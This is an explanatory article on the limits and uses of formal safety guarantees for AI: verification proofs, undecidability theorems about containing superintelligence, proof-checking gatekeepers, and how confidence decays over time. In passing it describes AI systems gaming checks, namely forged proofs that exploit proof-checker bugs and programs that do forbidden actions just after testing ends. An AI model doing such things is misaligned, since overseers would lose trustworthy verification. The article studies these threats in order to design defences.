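# Can AI Safety Be Guaranteed for Every Case and for Good? The Limits and Uses of High-Assurance Methods

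## What a safety guarantee promises

A safety guarantee is a proof that a stated system meets a stated specification under stated assumptions, or a proven bound on the probability that the system does harm. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to present evidence of very low failure rates before anyone relies on their products, a practice engineers call high assurance. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that artificial intelligence (AI) systems above some threshold of risk or capability should meet standards at least as strict, and named a family of proposals for meeting such standards Guaranteed Safe AI.

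AI developers have mostly relied on testing a model, asking people to attack it, and repairing the faults that turn up. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

### Testing a program and proving it correct

A sorting program shows the difference between measuring and proving. A tester gives the program a list, checks whether it comes back in order, and tries another. Each success shows only that the program works for that list, and a list of just twenty different items can be arranged in more than two billion billion orders. A proof is based on the program's code and covers every list.

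De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, tried to write such a proof for TimSort, the standard sorting program in Java, Android and Python. They put the number of devices that use it "well into the billions". Java's maintainers believed they had fixed a known bug in TimSort, but the proof failed because the program was still broken.

TimSort sorts a list by cutting it into stretches that are already in order and merging neighbouring stretches as it goes. It keeps a stack of their lengths, and its design requires each length to be greater than the next one and greater than the next two added together. This requirement is meant to be an invariant, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Because it keeps the stack short, the Java programmers had reserved room for at most 40 entries. But the merging step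 checked only the top of the stack. Given the lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, the program merges 25 and 20 into 45, checks 80, 45 and 30, and stops. It doesn't check the 120, which is now smaller than 80 plus 45. De Gouw and colleagues used this gap to build a list of 67,108,864 items that needs 41 places on the stack, and Java's sorting program crashed on it.

They then corrected the merging step and gave a machine-checked proof that the repaired program ends normally on every input. They did not prove that the list comes out sorted, which is what most people would take "verified sorting program" to mean. Java's maintainers chose a simpler repair, giving the stack more room, without a machine-checked proof. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, later found another bug in the Java version that can make sorting fail.

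### The four parts of a guarantee

The value of a guarantee depends on which system and inputs it covers, how long it holds, and what it assumes. A small example lets us change these one at a time. In *water level controller*, Bredereke (2003) worked with students on the example of a water tank whose level is controlled by a valve. The level starts at 1, rises by 1 unit per unit of time while the valve is open, and falls by 2 while it is closed. The controller orders the valve to close when the level reaches 10 and to open when it drops to 5, and the valve takes 2 units of time to respond.

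The water keeps rising during the delay before draining starts, so the peak is 10 + 2 × 1 = 12. It keeps falling during the delay before filling starts, so the lowest point is 5 − 2 × 2 = 1. The cycle then repeats, and the level stays between 1 and 12 forever. For a filling rate *r*, a draining rate *s* and a delay *d*, the peak is 10 + *rd* and the lowest point is 5 − *sd*. Suppose the specification is that the level never passes 12.

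This proof covers one controller. If somebody moves the closing order from level 10 to level 11, the peak becomes 13 and the proof no longer applies. With AI, even defining the system's boundary takes some care. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) asks for a written statement of what lies inside the assured boundary, what counts as environment and what is out of scope. In its example, a company called RobotCorp vouches for a coding agent as configured, but not for the Gemini 2.5 model it runs on.

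The tank's input is the inflow, and the guarantee covers any rate *r* up to 1. If a storm pushes *r* to 1.5, the peak rises to 13. Claims about AI systems have similar limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data sources, a claim that does not cover an outsider who submits a photograph.

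How long a guarantee must hold affects how hard it is to prove. Starting from level 1, the water takes 11 units of time to reach level 12 even if the valve never closes, so a guarantee for the first ten units holds with the controller switched off. Only a longer guarantee needs the argument about peaks and delays.

That argument in turn assumes a delay of 2. If the valve stiffens until *d* is 3, the peak is 13 and the calculated trough is −1, so the tank runs dry. The proof is still correct for a delay of 2, but it no longer applies to the plant's valve.

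### Two meanings of "universal", and what "long-run" adds

People who ask for a universal guarantee may want one method that can judge every AI system, or one system that is safe in every situation. Evidence that one of these is impossible is of little use in judging whether the other is possible.

A universal method for tanks would give the right verdict on any controller. No such method exists for programs in general. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved that no set of rules can approve every safe program and no unsafe one if each approval must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. This result does not rule out a gatekeeper that judges fewer programs and is right about the ones it approves.

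A universally safe tank would stay below 12 in any storm and with any broken part. Before anyone can prove this, somebody has to describe "any situation" in mathematical terms, and the guarantee won't cover anything the description leaves out.

A sound guarantee can still cover every agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes placing an AI agent inside a program, the Airlock, through which all its actions must pass. In the paper's example, an agent arranging a family's holiday may commit at most 2,000 euros and may send the passport only to the consulate. With each request, the agent must supply a proof that the step respects these terms, and the Airlock blocks the step if the proof fails its check. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the terms hold for every agent, including a malicious one. This does not conflict with Pérez-Acle's theorem, because the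 Airlock never decides whether an agent is safe. It also blocks a harmless step if the agent cannot find a proof. The guarantee applies to the Airlock and depends on correct Airlock software and accurate descriptions of what each tool does.

A long-run guarantee has no end date, so it must hold even as the system, its surroundings and the way people use it change. The tank proof covers unlimited time, but it assumes that the valve never ages. If the tank's rim is at 13 and the delay grows by a tenth of a unit each year, the water reaches the rim after ten years, even if nobody changes the controller. AI systems and their circumstances are likely to change faster, because developers update the systems and users find new uses for them. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI itself to create situations without precedent.

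Small doubts about the assumptions also add up over time. If the description of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a proof covering *n* steps justifies confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. As one remedy, they suggest deploying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

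### What a verifier does and what it rests on

A verifier is the procedure that checks a system, or its output, against the specification. It is sound if it never approves anything that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects anything that meets it. For the tank, the peak stays within 12 exactly when *rd* is at most 2. A verifier that approves only designs with *rd* of at most 1 is sound but incomplete, because it rejects safe designs with *rd* above 1 and up to 2. A verifier that rejects every design is also sound, but useless. Safety depends on soundness, while incompleteness keeps some good systems from being used.

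The same trade-off applies to the description of the surroundings. A sound overapproximation is a model that includes every outcome that can happen, and possibly some that can't. For example, "the inflow is between 0 and 1" is a sound overapproximation if the real inflow never exceeds 1. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, emphasizes this point because it means that a model can support a guarantee without predicting anything exactly.

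Verifiers often work with certificates, mathematical objects such as proofs that are hard to find but easy to check. This matters for AI because a system can find a proof without being trustworthy. Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language and proof checker Lean, gives an example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). An AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data for every input under one gigabyte. Lean checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent.

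A proof in Lean depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean anything: the checker, the hardware, the specification and the assumptions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent attacked the new zlib with 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find a flaw in the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a proof, and another in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on.

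The checker can fail too. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a flaw that could let a malicious program get any false theorem accepted. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that a sham disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, had passed both Lean's own checker and an independent one called Nanoda. Lean's developers explain that Nanoda had a separate bug and that a single forged proof could exploit both bugs.

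Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in an older mailing-list thread with Schmalz that he had never seen work spoilt by a bug in a proof checker, but had seen much spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. His experience comes from people who wanted their proofs to be right, so it may not carry over to an AI system that gains by passing the check. De Moura expects more exploits like the forged proof. Still, Lean's developers had a repair ready within days of that proof's publication, whereas a wrong specification can stand for years because every check succeeds. For example, a tank whose valve never opens satisfies the specification "the level never passes 12" but supplies no water.

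Extending the proof to cover more of the trusted base gives people more to check. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a forum post by engineers who write such proofs, points out that a proof covering the compiler, the chip or the physics of a reactor needs a much longer statement of what it proves, which someone then has to review.

### How strong a guarantee can be

Guarantees also differ in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). The levels fall into four broad kinds.

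| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no proof | The specification holds in every case that the assumptions allow | Two subsystems never run at the same time | 9–10 |
| Proven probability bound | The chance of a violation is no greater than a stated number | At most a 1% chance that a part exceeds 15°C | 9–10 |
| Converging estimate | The estimate approaches a correct bound as computation grows | A current estimate of 1%, which more computation may revise | 6–8 |
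| Test result | How the system behaved in the cases tried | A car drives a million miles without intervention | 1–5 |

Under the definition given at the outset, only a yes-or-no proof or a proven bound is a safety guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues use a looser standard that also includes some converging estimates. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the current estimate may miss an entire failure mode that further computation would reveal. At level 8, the verifier at least establishes how much it has not covered.

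Test results also depend on assumptions, though testers seldom write them down. The million miles are evidence about the next million only if traffic stays the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. A proven bound of 1% similarly depends on its world model, the mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. If the model leaves out something that can happen, the true risk may be higher than 1%.

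A guarantee's strength is also separate from its breadth. The proof that the tank is safe for its first ten units of time is as strong as a proof can be, but it guarantees almost nothing because it doesn't cover any later time.

### Whether it can be done and whether it is worth doing

Critics often treat two questions as one: whether anyone can obtain guarantees that are universal (in either sense) and lasting, and whether guarantees are worth working on at all. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes an essay objecting that proofs will concern only simplified models of the world and will hold at best "over short periods of time". The reply grants that guarantees are relative to a model and disclaims any promise of complete safety, but defends the research as an investment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly judges that the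 methods of the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems, but that work on those methods should continue.

A guarantee may still be worth seeking even if no method can provide one in every case. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. That result doesn't rule out a proof for a particular program, and De Gouw and colleagues proved that a repaired version of the sorting algorithm TimSort finishes on every input. While attempting the proof, they found a crash that years of use had not revealed.

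The example does not show that guarantees for AI are worth the effort. A sorting program can be specified in one sentence, and its surroundings hardly matter. A guarantee for an AI system that advises people or runs machinery might hold exactly as stated while the serious dangers come from inputs it does not cover or arise after it expires. Its value depends on how much of the danger a provable statement can cover, and on what the same effort would have achieved in testing.

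## Theorems on certifying every AI system

The most ambitious guarantee would come from a program that reads the code of any AI system and always correctly decides whether the system is safe. Theorems from the 1930s and 1950s show that nobody can write such a program. Several papers since 2021 have applied these theorems to AI, and some draw much broader conclusions than the proofs support.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

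A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will finish, but one that counts up from ten and stops at zero will run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish on that input. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always determine whether a program will finish on a given input or run forever. If a checker could always give the right answer, someone could use it to write a program, Contrary, that takes another program's code as input. Contrary uses the checker to find out whether that program finishes when given its own code. If the checker answers "finishes", Contrary runs forever. If it answers "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker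 answers, so no checker can always be right. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no program always finishes with the right answer.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on a program's behaviour, not on how it is written. "Never prints a customer's password" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than a thousand lines" is a property of the code itself, which a checker can verify by counting. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. A useful definition of safety is both semantic and non-trivial, since it concerns what a system does and separates some systems from others.

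### Turning a safety checker into a halting checker

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to prove a theorem about harm. Suppose a checker called Harm always determines correctly whether a program will hurt people when it runs on given data. For any program *T* and input *I*, we can write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation from the outside world, then carries out an act that harms people. *T* can't hurt anyone itself because it runs in isolation. The new program reaches the harmful act only if *T* finishes, so it is harmful exactly when *T* finishes on *I*.

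*T* finishes if Harm returns "harmful" for the new program and runs forever if Harm returns "harmless". Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input, which Turing proved impossible. The argument works for any definition of harm that some program can meet, however fast the computer is.

Pérez-Acle gives an example of a program only a few lines long. It goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is that no such number exists, and searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found none. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so nobody can certify the program as safe without proving the conjecture.

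Anyone can confirm that a program is unsafe, however, by running it until the forbidden operation occurs. Pérez-Acle proved that, in general, evidence can confirm every violation of a "never" rule but not every case of compliance. Some rules are harder to check, because no method can confirm either all violations or all cases of compliance. Suppose a program must publish the same text whichever of two secrets it holds. One copy has published a page, while another copy, holding the other secret, has published nothing so far. The second copy may have stopped, which would reveal the secret, or it may only be slow.

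### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues studied superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. By their definition, such a machine is containable if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A strategy that blocks every action would prevent all harm, but it would not count as containment because it would also block harmless actions. They proved that no control can be both sound and complete. The paper's title suggests a stronger result, as does the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release about it, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

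The theorem about Harm concerns all programs. To apply it to a single AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program. Predicting what this machine does on every input would then require solving the halting problem for all programs. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling, but argue that such restrictions would make a machine useless for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. They don't prove this claim, and most of the later disagreement is about it.

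They also don't think that undecidability makes ordinary computing dangerous. They point out that nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people have good reason to feel safe using their phones. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They conclude that, in practice, a harm checker must accept an error rate that could be very small but not zero. This holds for a checker that must give a verdict on every program, but one that may refuse to approve a program can avoid ever approving a harmful one.

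### Building systems that are safe by construction

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) also start from Rice's theorem but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume there is already a judge, a program that reads an AI model's input and output and approves or rejects the output. A model is aligned if the judge would approve its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can determine whether an arbitrary model is aligned. Melo and colleagues illustrate this with a model that runs the verifier on its own code and, if the verdict is "aligned", produces an output the judge rejects.

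But engineers can avoid starting with an arbitrary model by building systems from a few components that they have proved to be aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment. Every system they build this way is aligned. There are infinitely many such systems, and a computer could list them all one by one, which is what Melo and colleagues mean by an enumerable set of provably aligned systems.

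Their simplest construction is a filter. If the judge approves the model's output, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system returns a standard output that the judge is known to accept. The combined system is aligned even if the model inside it is not, but as with the Airlock described earlier, the proof covers only the filter.

The filter needs a correct judge, and Melo and colleagues describe writing one as the main practical difficulty. The filter also needs an acceptable output for every input, and there may be none for a driverless car that is already sliding towards a wall.

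The model must also finish computing, or the judge will have nothing to examine. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), explains how this can fail. Developers make a language model stop after a fixed number of steps, so each reply is certain to end. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly may never stop, and a judge that examines single replies does not cover what the agent does over the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They note that this makes the agent's alignment decidable but does not make the agent aligned.

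### When the checker is itself an AI

A capable AI might do the checking. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once, under unusually strict definitions of these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may reply "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

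The proof uses a program that runs the AI on the program's own code to determine whether the program finishes. If the AI answers "finishes", the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. A safe AI can't answer "finishes", because the program would then run forever and the answer would be false, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that the AI is safe can therefore prove that the program finishes, but the AI can never give that answer.

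Retraining the AI to handle this program doesn't help, since the same construction produces a new program for the retrained AI. A time limit doesn't remove the problem either. For any limit of *T* steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not finish in time. Anyone who trusts the AI can prove this with a short argument, but the AI itself must work for nearly *T* steps or reply "don't know". They also relax the definition of safety to let the AI state probabilities that are wrong by up to 0.25. Even then, the AI must abstain on some program that finishes with a probability of at least 99%.

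This theorem limits what a safe AI can do, but it does not show that a capable AI must be dangerous. An AI that replies "don't know" about the contrived program is still safe in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense. It does not count as an AGI, because their definition disqualifies a system for a single failure. By "safe" they mean that a system makes no false statements, not that it causes no harm. They acknowledge that such an AI could solve a vast number of interesting problems, but suggest that general-purpose systems may sometimes face questions about themselves.

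### Finite computers: decidable but expensive

Turing's proof concerns programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so a program running on a fixed input must either halt or return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps. If it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same cycle forever. A checker can therefore run the program for 2ᵐ steps, and if nothing forbidden has happened by then, it never will. Safety is decidable for such a machine, but the checking may take far too long. For a million bits, about the memory of a home computer in the 1980s, 2ᵐ has more than 300,000 digits.

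Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that reads code can give a correct verdict on every program sooner than running it would. In the proof, programs may run for at most *T* steps, and one of them runs the checker on its own code, performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it within *T* steps is therefore wrong. A checker that is always right must take about *T* steps on some programs, which is no faster than running them in a sealed environment and blocking the forbidden operation if it comes up. Checking can be faster on every program only if the checker sometimes gives a wrong verdict or none at all.

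These programs exist only to defeat a checker, but neural networks can be hard to check even when they weren't designed to be. Many networks consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once we fix which units are on, meaning their totals are positive, the network becomes a linear formula that a computer can check easily. But *n* units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so 300 units can have more patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe.

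*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) builds on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that this problem is NP-complete, even for linear specifications and a limited range of inputs. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed input breaks the specification by running the network. But no known method always finds such an input, or shows that none exists, in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no such method exists.

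Agarwal considers this the relevant result for today's large language models. They process a limited amount of text at a time and calculate with limited precision, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them.

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and a particular network may be easy to check. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, asks for guarantees that hold in the worst case, and argues that verifying them is about as hard as the NP-complete problem above, even if the specification tolerates some error. Yao also concludes that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the engineering sense, because safety engineers need a full list of the ways a system can fail, and people use AI where nobody can write one. This conclusion is too sweeping for small networks, since a verifier can check a written specification on every permitted input without a list of failures. Agarwal describes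 exact verification as practical for embedded controllers and other moderate-sized networks.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects to the proposal by Melo and colleagues that AI should consist of finite machines that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that safety is decidable for one fixed machine, although the worst specifications are at least as hard to check as NP-complete problems. But safety is still undecidable for all finite machines at once.

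This second result rests on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite table can record a program's whole run, with one row for each step, if and only if the program finishes. A method that could determine whether a statement holds for all finite tables could therefore determine whether any table records the program's finished run, which would solve the halting problem.

An engineer who certifies one machine on known hardware doesn't need a guarantee for every possible machine. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI that can modify itself might turn into any of those machines (see the next section).

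### A trilemma, and a verifier that reads the weights

Agarwal combines these limits into a trilemma. A verifier can have any two of the following properties but not all three at once: being sound, complete and tractable (finishing in polynomial time). An exact solver is sound and complete but may take exponential time. A verifier that approves only what it can prove quickly is sound and tractable but rejects some good systems. A verifier that approves everything is complete and tractable but not sound.

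For ReLU networks, the trilemma follows from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP. Agarwal adds a second argument that is supposed to work even if P = NP. It uses a family of simple systems, each of which takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if that number is greater than the system's single parameter θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be no more than 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they behave differently only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06.

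Suppose a verifier tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and both systems output 1 every time. A sound verifier can't approve the bad system, so it must also reject the good one. More tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. After *n* tests, at least one untested gap is 1/(*n* + 1) wide or wider. If the cut-off for alignment lies in the middle of that gap, the verifier must reject aligned systems whose values of θ fill at least half of it. Those values make up at least 5% of the whole range after nine tests and at least 0.05% after 999.

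This reasoning is correct only for a verifier that is limited to trying inputs and looking at the outputs. Under Agarwal's definition, the verifier also receives the system itself, including its parameters, so it can compare θ with 0.05. It approves a system with θ = 0.04, for example, and rejects one with θ = 0.06. This single comparison gives the right answer for every system in the family. The verifier is therefore sound, complete and tractable, and the example refutes the claim it was meant to illustrate.

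Agarwal's second argument wrongly assumes that a verifier must reach the same verdict on any two systems that give the same outputs in every test. Such systems may still have different parameters, and a verifier that reads the parameters can tell them apart. In a large network, the answer is harder to read off than a single number, but the obstacle is the computational difficulty that Katz and colleagues identified rather than a shortage of tests. If P equaled NP, a verifier with access to the weights could check linear specifications of ReLU networks in polynomial time. Agarwal's argument still applies to an outside auditor who can only send questions to a model and read its replies. A later section covers the limits of such testing.

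Agarwal's experiment also depends on reading the weights. It used a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 for every input in a certain square. The verifier used the weights to calculate the lowest and highest value each unit could take, which covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. It certified regions of up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for regions of 64% or more. For the whole square, it could show only that the output was at least 0.0002.

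The failure came from the rough method of calculation, although Agarwal presents it as a confirmation of the trilemma. With two inputs, 32 units can produce at most 529 on-off patterns, and a computer could check them all exactly in moments. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may break the specification somewhere in the square, in which case withholding approval was correct.

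### Verifying only what engineers design to be verifiable

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Agarwal, Yao and the theorem about harm to argue that alignment is not solvable, but grants that narrow versions of the problem may be. The main reply to arguments of this kind is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. It points out that Rice's theorem concerns methods that must work for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. No method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict.

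The history of the halting problem supports this reply. Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 very small programs that researchers believed, but had not proved, would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a machine-checked proof that settled them all, even though the general problem is undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, so they assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even a very capable AI may not need to, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. CSER concedes that an AI can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

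Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose having AI discover useful algorithms and write programs, along with proofs that the programs meet a specification. Hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. The program that checks the proofs can be very small, and they mention one with only 300 lines of code. They expect that most programs in use would not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Instead, other software would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

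The undecidability theorems don't apply to this plan, because nobody would have to judge a program that came without a proof. The plan depends on whether ordinary code can do what neural networks do. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think networks are better than code at learning but not at carrying out what they have learned. Alfonseca and colleagues claim the opposite, that restricted programs can't solve society's hardest problems. Both claims are predictions about engineering, and no theorem in this section settles which is right.

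AI agents that write and run their own code are closer to the case Alfonseca and colleagues considered, since the code could be almost anything. A gatekeeper can restrict these agents to programs it can check. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some that are harmless.

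Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary programs cause difficulty. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and those usually performed the forbidden operation within the first six steps. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. Sound methods certified 98.2% of 483,641 very short programs as safe. Random programs are not designed to evade tests, however, and an AI might write programs that perform the forbidden operation just after a test ends.

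A gatekeeper that requires proof does better against such an AI. For any sound gatekeeper, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own approval by the gatekeeper and performs the forbidden operation if it finds that approval. A sound gatekeeper can never approve this program, so the search never ends and the program does no harm. The only drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects a harmless program.

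### Does every true safety property have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro also give a theoretical reason to insist on proofs. Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his better-known incompleteness theorems, states that any statement true in all models has a proof. They add that computers have only finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, "there *must* be a way to violate it", which a powerful AI might find.

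The theorem applies only to statements that are true "in all models" of the axioms. A model here is any mathematical structure in which the axioms hold, and a set of axioms usually has many. A safety property might be true of the actual system but false in another structure that satisfies the same axioms, and in that case the theorem doesn't guarantee that the property can be proved.

For example, a program could go through every possible proof from the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can write almost all their proofs, and open a safe if one ends in a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the program will never open the safe, and no one can make it do so. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the program will never open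 the safe.

This does not contradict the completeness theorem. Some models of the axioms contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these models, the program finds a contradiction at a step whose number is one of the extra ones, which a real computer never reaches. Stronger axioms would prove that the program is safe, but they would not prove the same of a similar program that searches for contradictions in the stronger axioms.

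The program needs unlimited memory, so Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that it can't run on a real computer. Their conclusion is correct for a closed machine with finitely many states. If such a machine never does anything forbidden, a list of all the states it passes through is a proof of that. But the conclusion then follows from counting states, not from Gödel's theorem, and the list may be far too long to write down or check.

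The argument is even weaker when safety depends on the outside world. Suppose the axioms for the water tank described earlier put no limit on the inflow. Then nobody can prove that the water stays below level 12, even if the real inflow never exceeds 1 and the tank never overflows. The proof is missing because the axioms leave out the limit on inflow, and its absence gives an attacker no way to flood the plant. Tegmark and Omohundro argue more convincingly that people without a proof have to act without a guarantee, even if the system happens to be safe.

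### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

The theorems rule out a checker that takes any program as input, always finishes and is never wrong. If P ≠ NP, they also rule out a fast and exact checker for all ReLU networks. Pérez-Acle proved what remains possible for a gatekeeper that must admit some programs, must refuse others and may give either verdict on the rest. Such a gatekeeper can always reach a verdict and meet both requirements exactly when some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. No such set exists if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, but one may exist if it must admit only programs of a simple form.

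How useful this is depends on how many good systems the set leaves out. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest possible rule on tiny machines, admitting a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted no unsafe machines, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Machines this small can be checked exactly, so the rule rejected safe ones because it was crude, not because of undecidability. The theorems do not determine how many safe AI systems that people want to use a better rule would reject.

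## Theorems on why guarantees weaken with time

The theorems about universal checkers do not apply to a gatekeeper that approves only what it can prove, but its proofs still depend on a description of the world. Under the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, even a tiny chance ε of error per step adds up over n steps. If ε is one in a million, the bound falls to about 37% after a million steps, which a system making one decision per second reaches in less than twelve days. Keeping 99% confidence over a million steps requires an ε of about one in a hundred million, and keeping it for a year at one decision per second requires about one in three billion.

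### Adding up small risks

These figures are minimums, because a system can act safely even when its world model is wrong, for instance if the model overstates the inflow to a tank. A bound of 37% means the proof supports no more confidence than that, not that there is a 63% chance of harm.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each step carries a new chance of error, no larger than ε, even if all the earlier steps went well. In practice, the chances of error at different steps may be linked. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the model was wrong from the start, and otherwise it is right for good. Confidence then stays at 99.9999% however long the system runs. At the other extreme, the model might be certain to fail at exactly one of the million steps, with each step equally likely. The chance of error at any given step is still one in a million, but a guarantee covering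 all the steps is worthless. How fast a guarantee weakens therefore depends on how often new conditions arise.

If every step carries the same independent risk ε above zero, the chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. A guarantee with no end date therefore needs risks that shrink fast enough. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) states that, for a system that keeps modifying itself, the risks of all the steps must have a finite sum. Risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 0.64, and if they are independent, the chance of getting through every step is one half. Independent risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, and the chance of getting through *N* of those steps is 1/(*N* + 1), which approaches zero.

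A finite sum of risks can limit the lifetime risk even if the errors are linked, because the chance that at least one step fails is never greater than the sum of the separate risks. If the risks add up to 1%, the lifetime risk is at most 1%.

Violating the condition is not always a practical problem. If the risk at step *n* is 1% divided by *n*, the sum is infinite and failure is eventually certain. But the chance of no failure is still about 87% after a million steps, and it takes roughly 10³⁰ steps to fall to one half. The arithmetic allows long guarantees, but longer horizons require stronger evidence.

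*SGM* (2025), a proposal for controlling self-modification by statistical tests, treats the total risk from all changes as a budget for the system's whole life. A budget of 1% might allow a risk of 0.5% for the first change and 0.25% for the second, halving with each later change. By the twentieth change, the developer must show that the risk is no more than about one in a hundred million. *SGM* warns that starting a new budget forfeits the lifetime guarantee unless the developer has a separate argument for it. With a fresh 1% every year, the lower bound on the probability of no failure drops below one half after 69 years.

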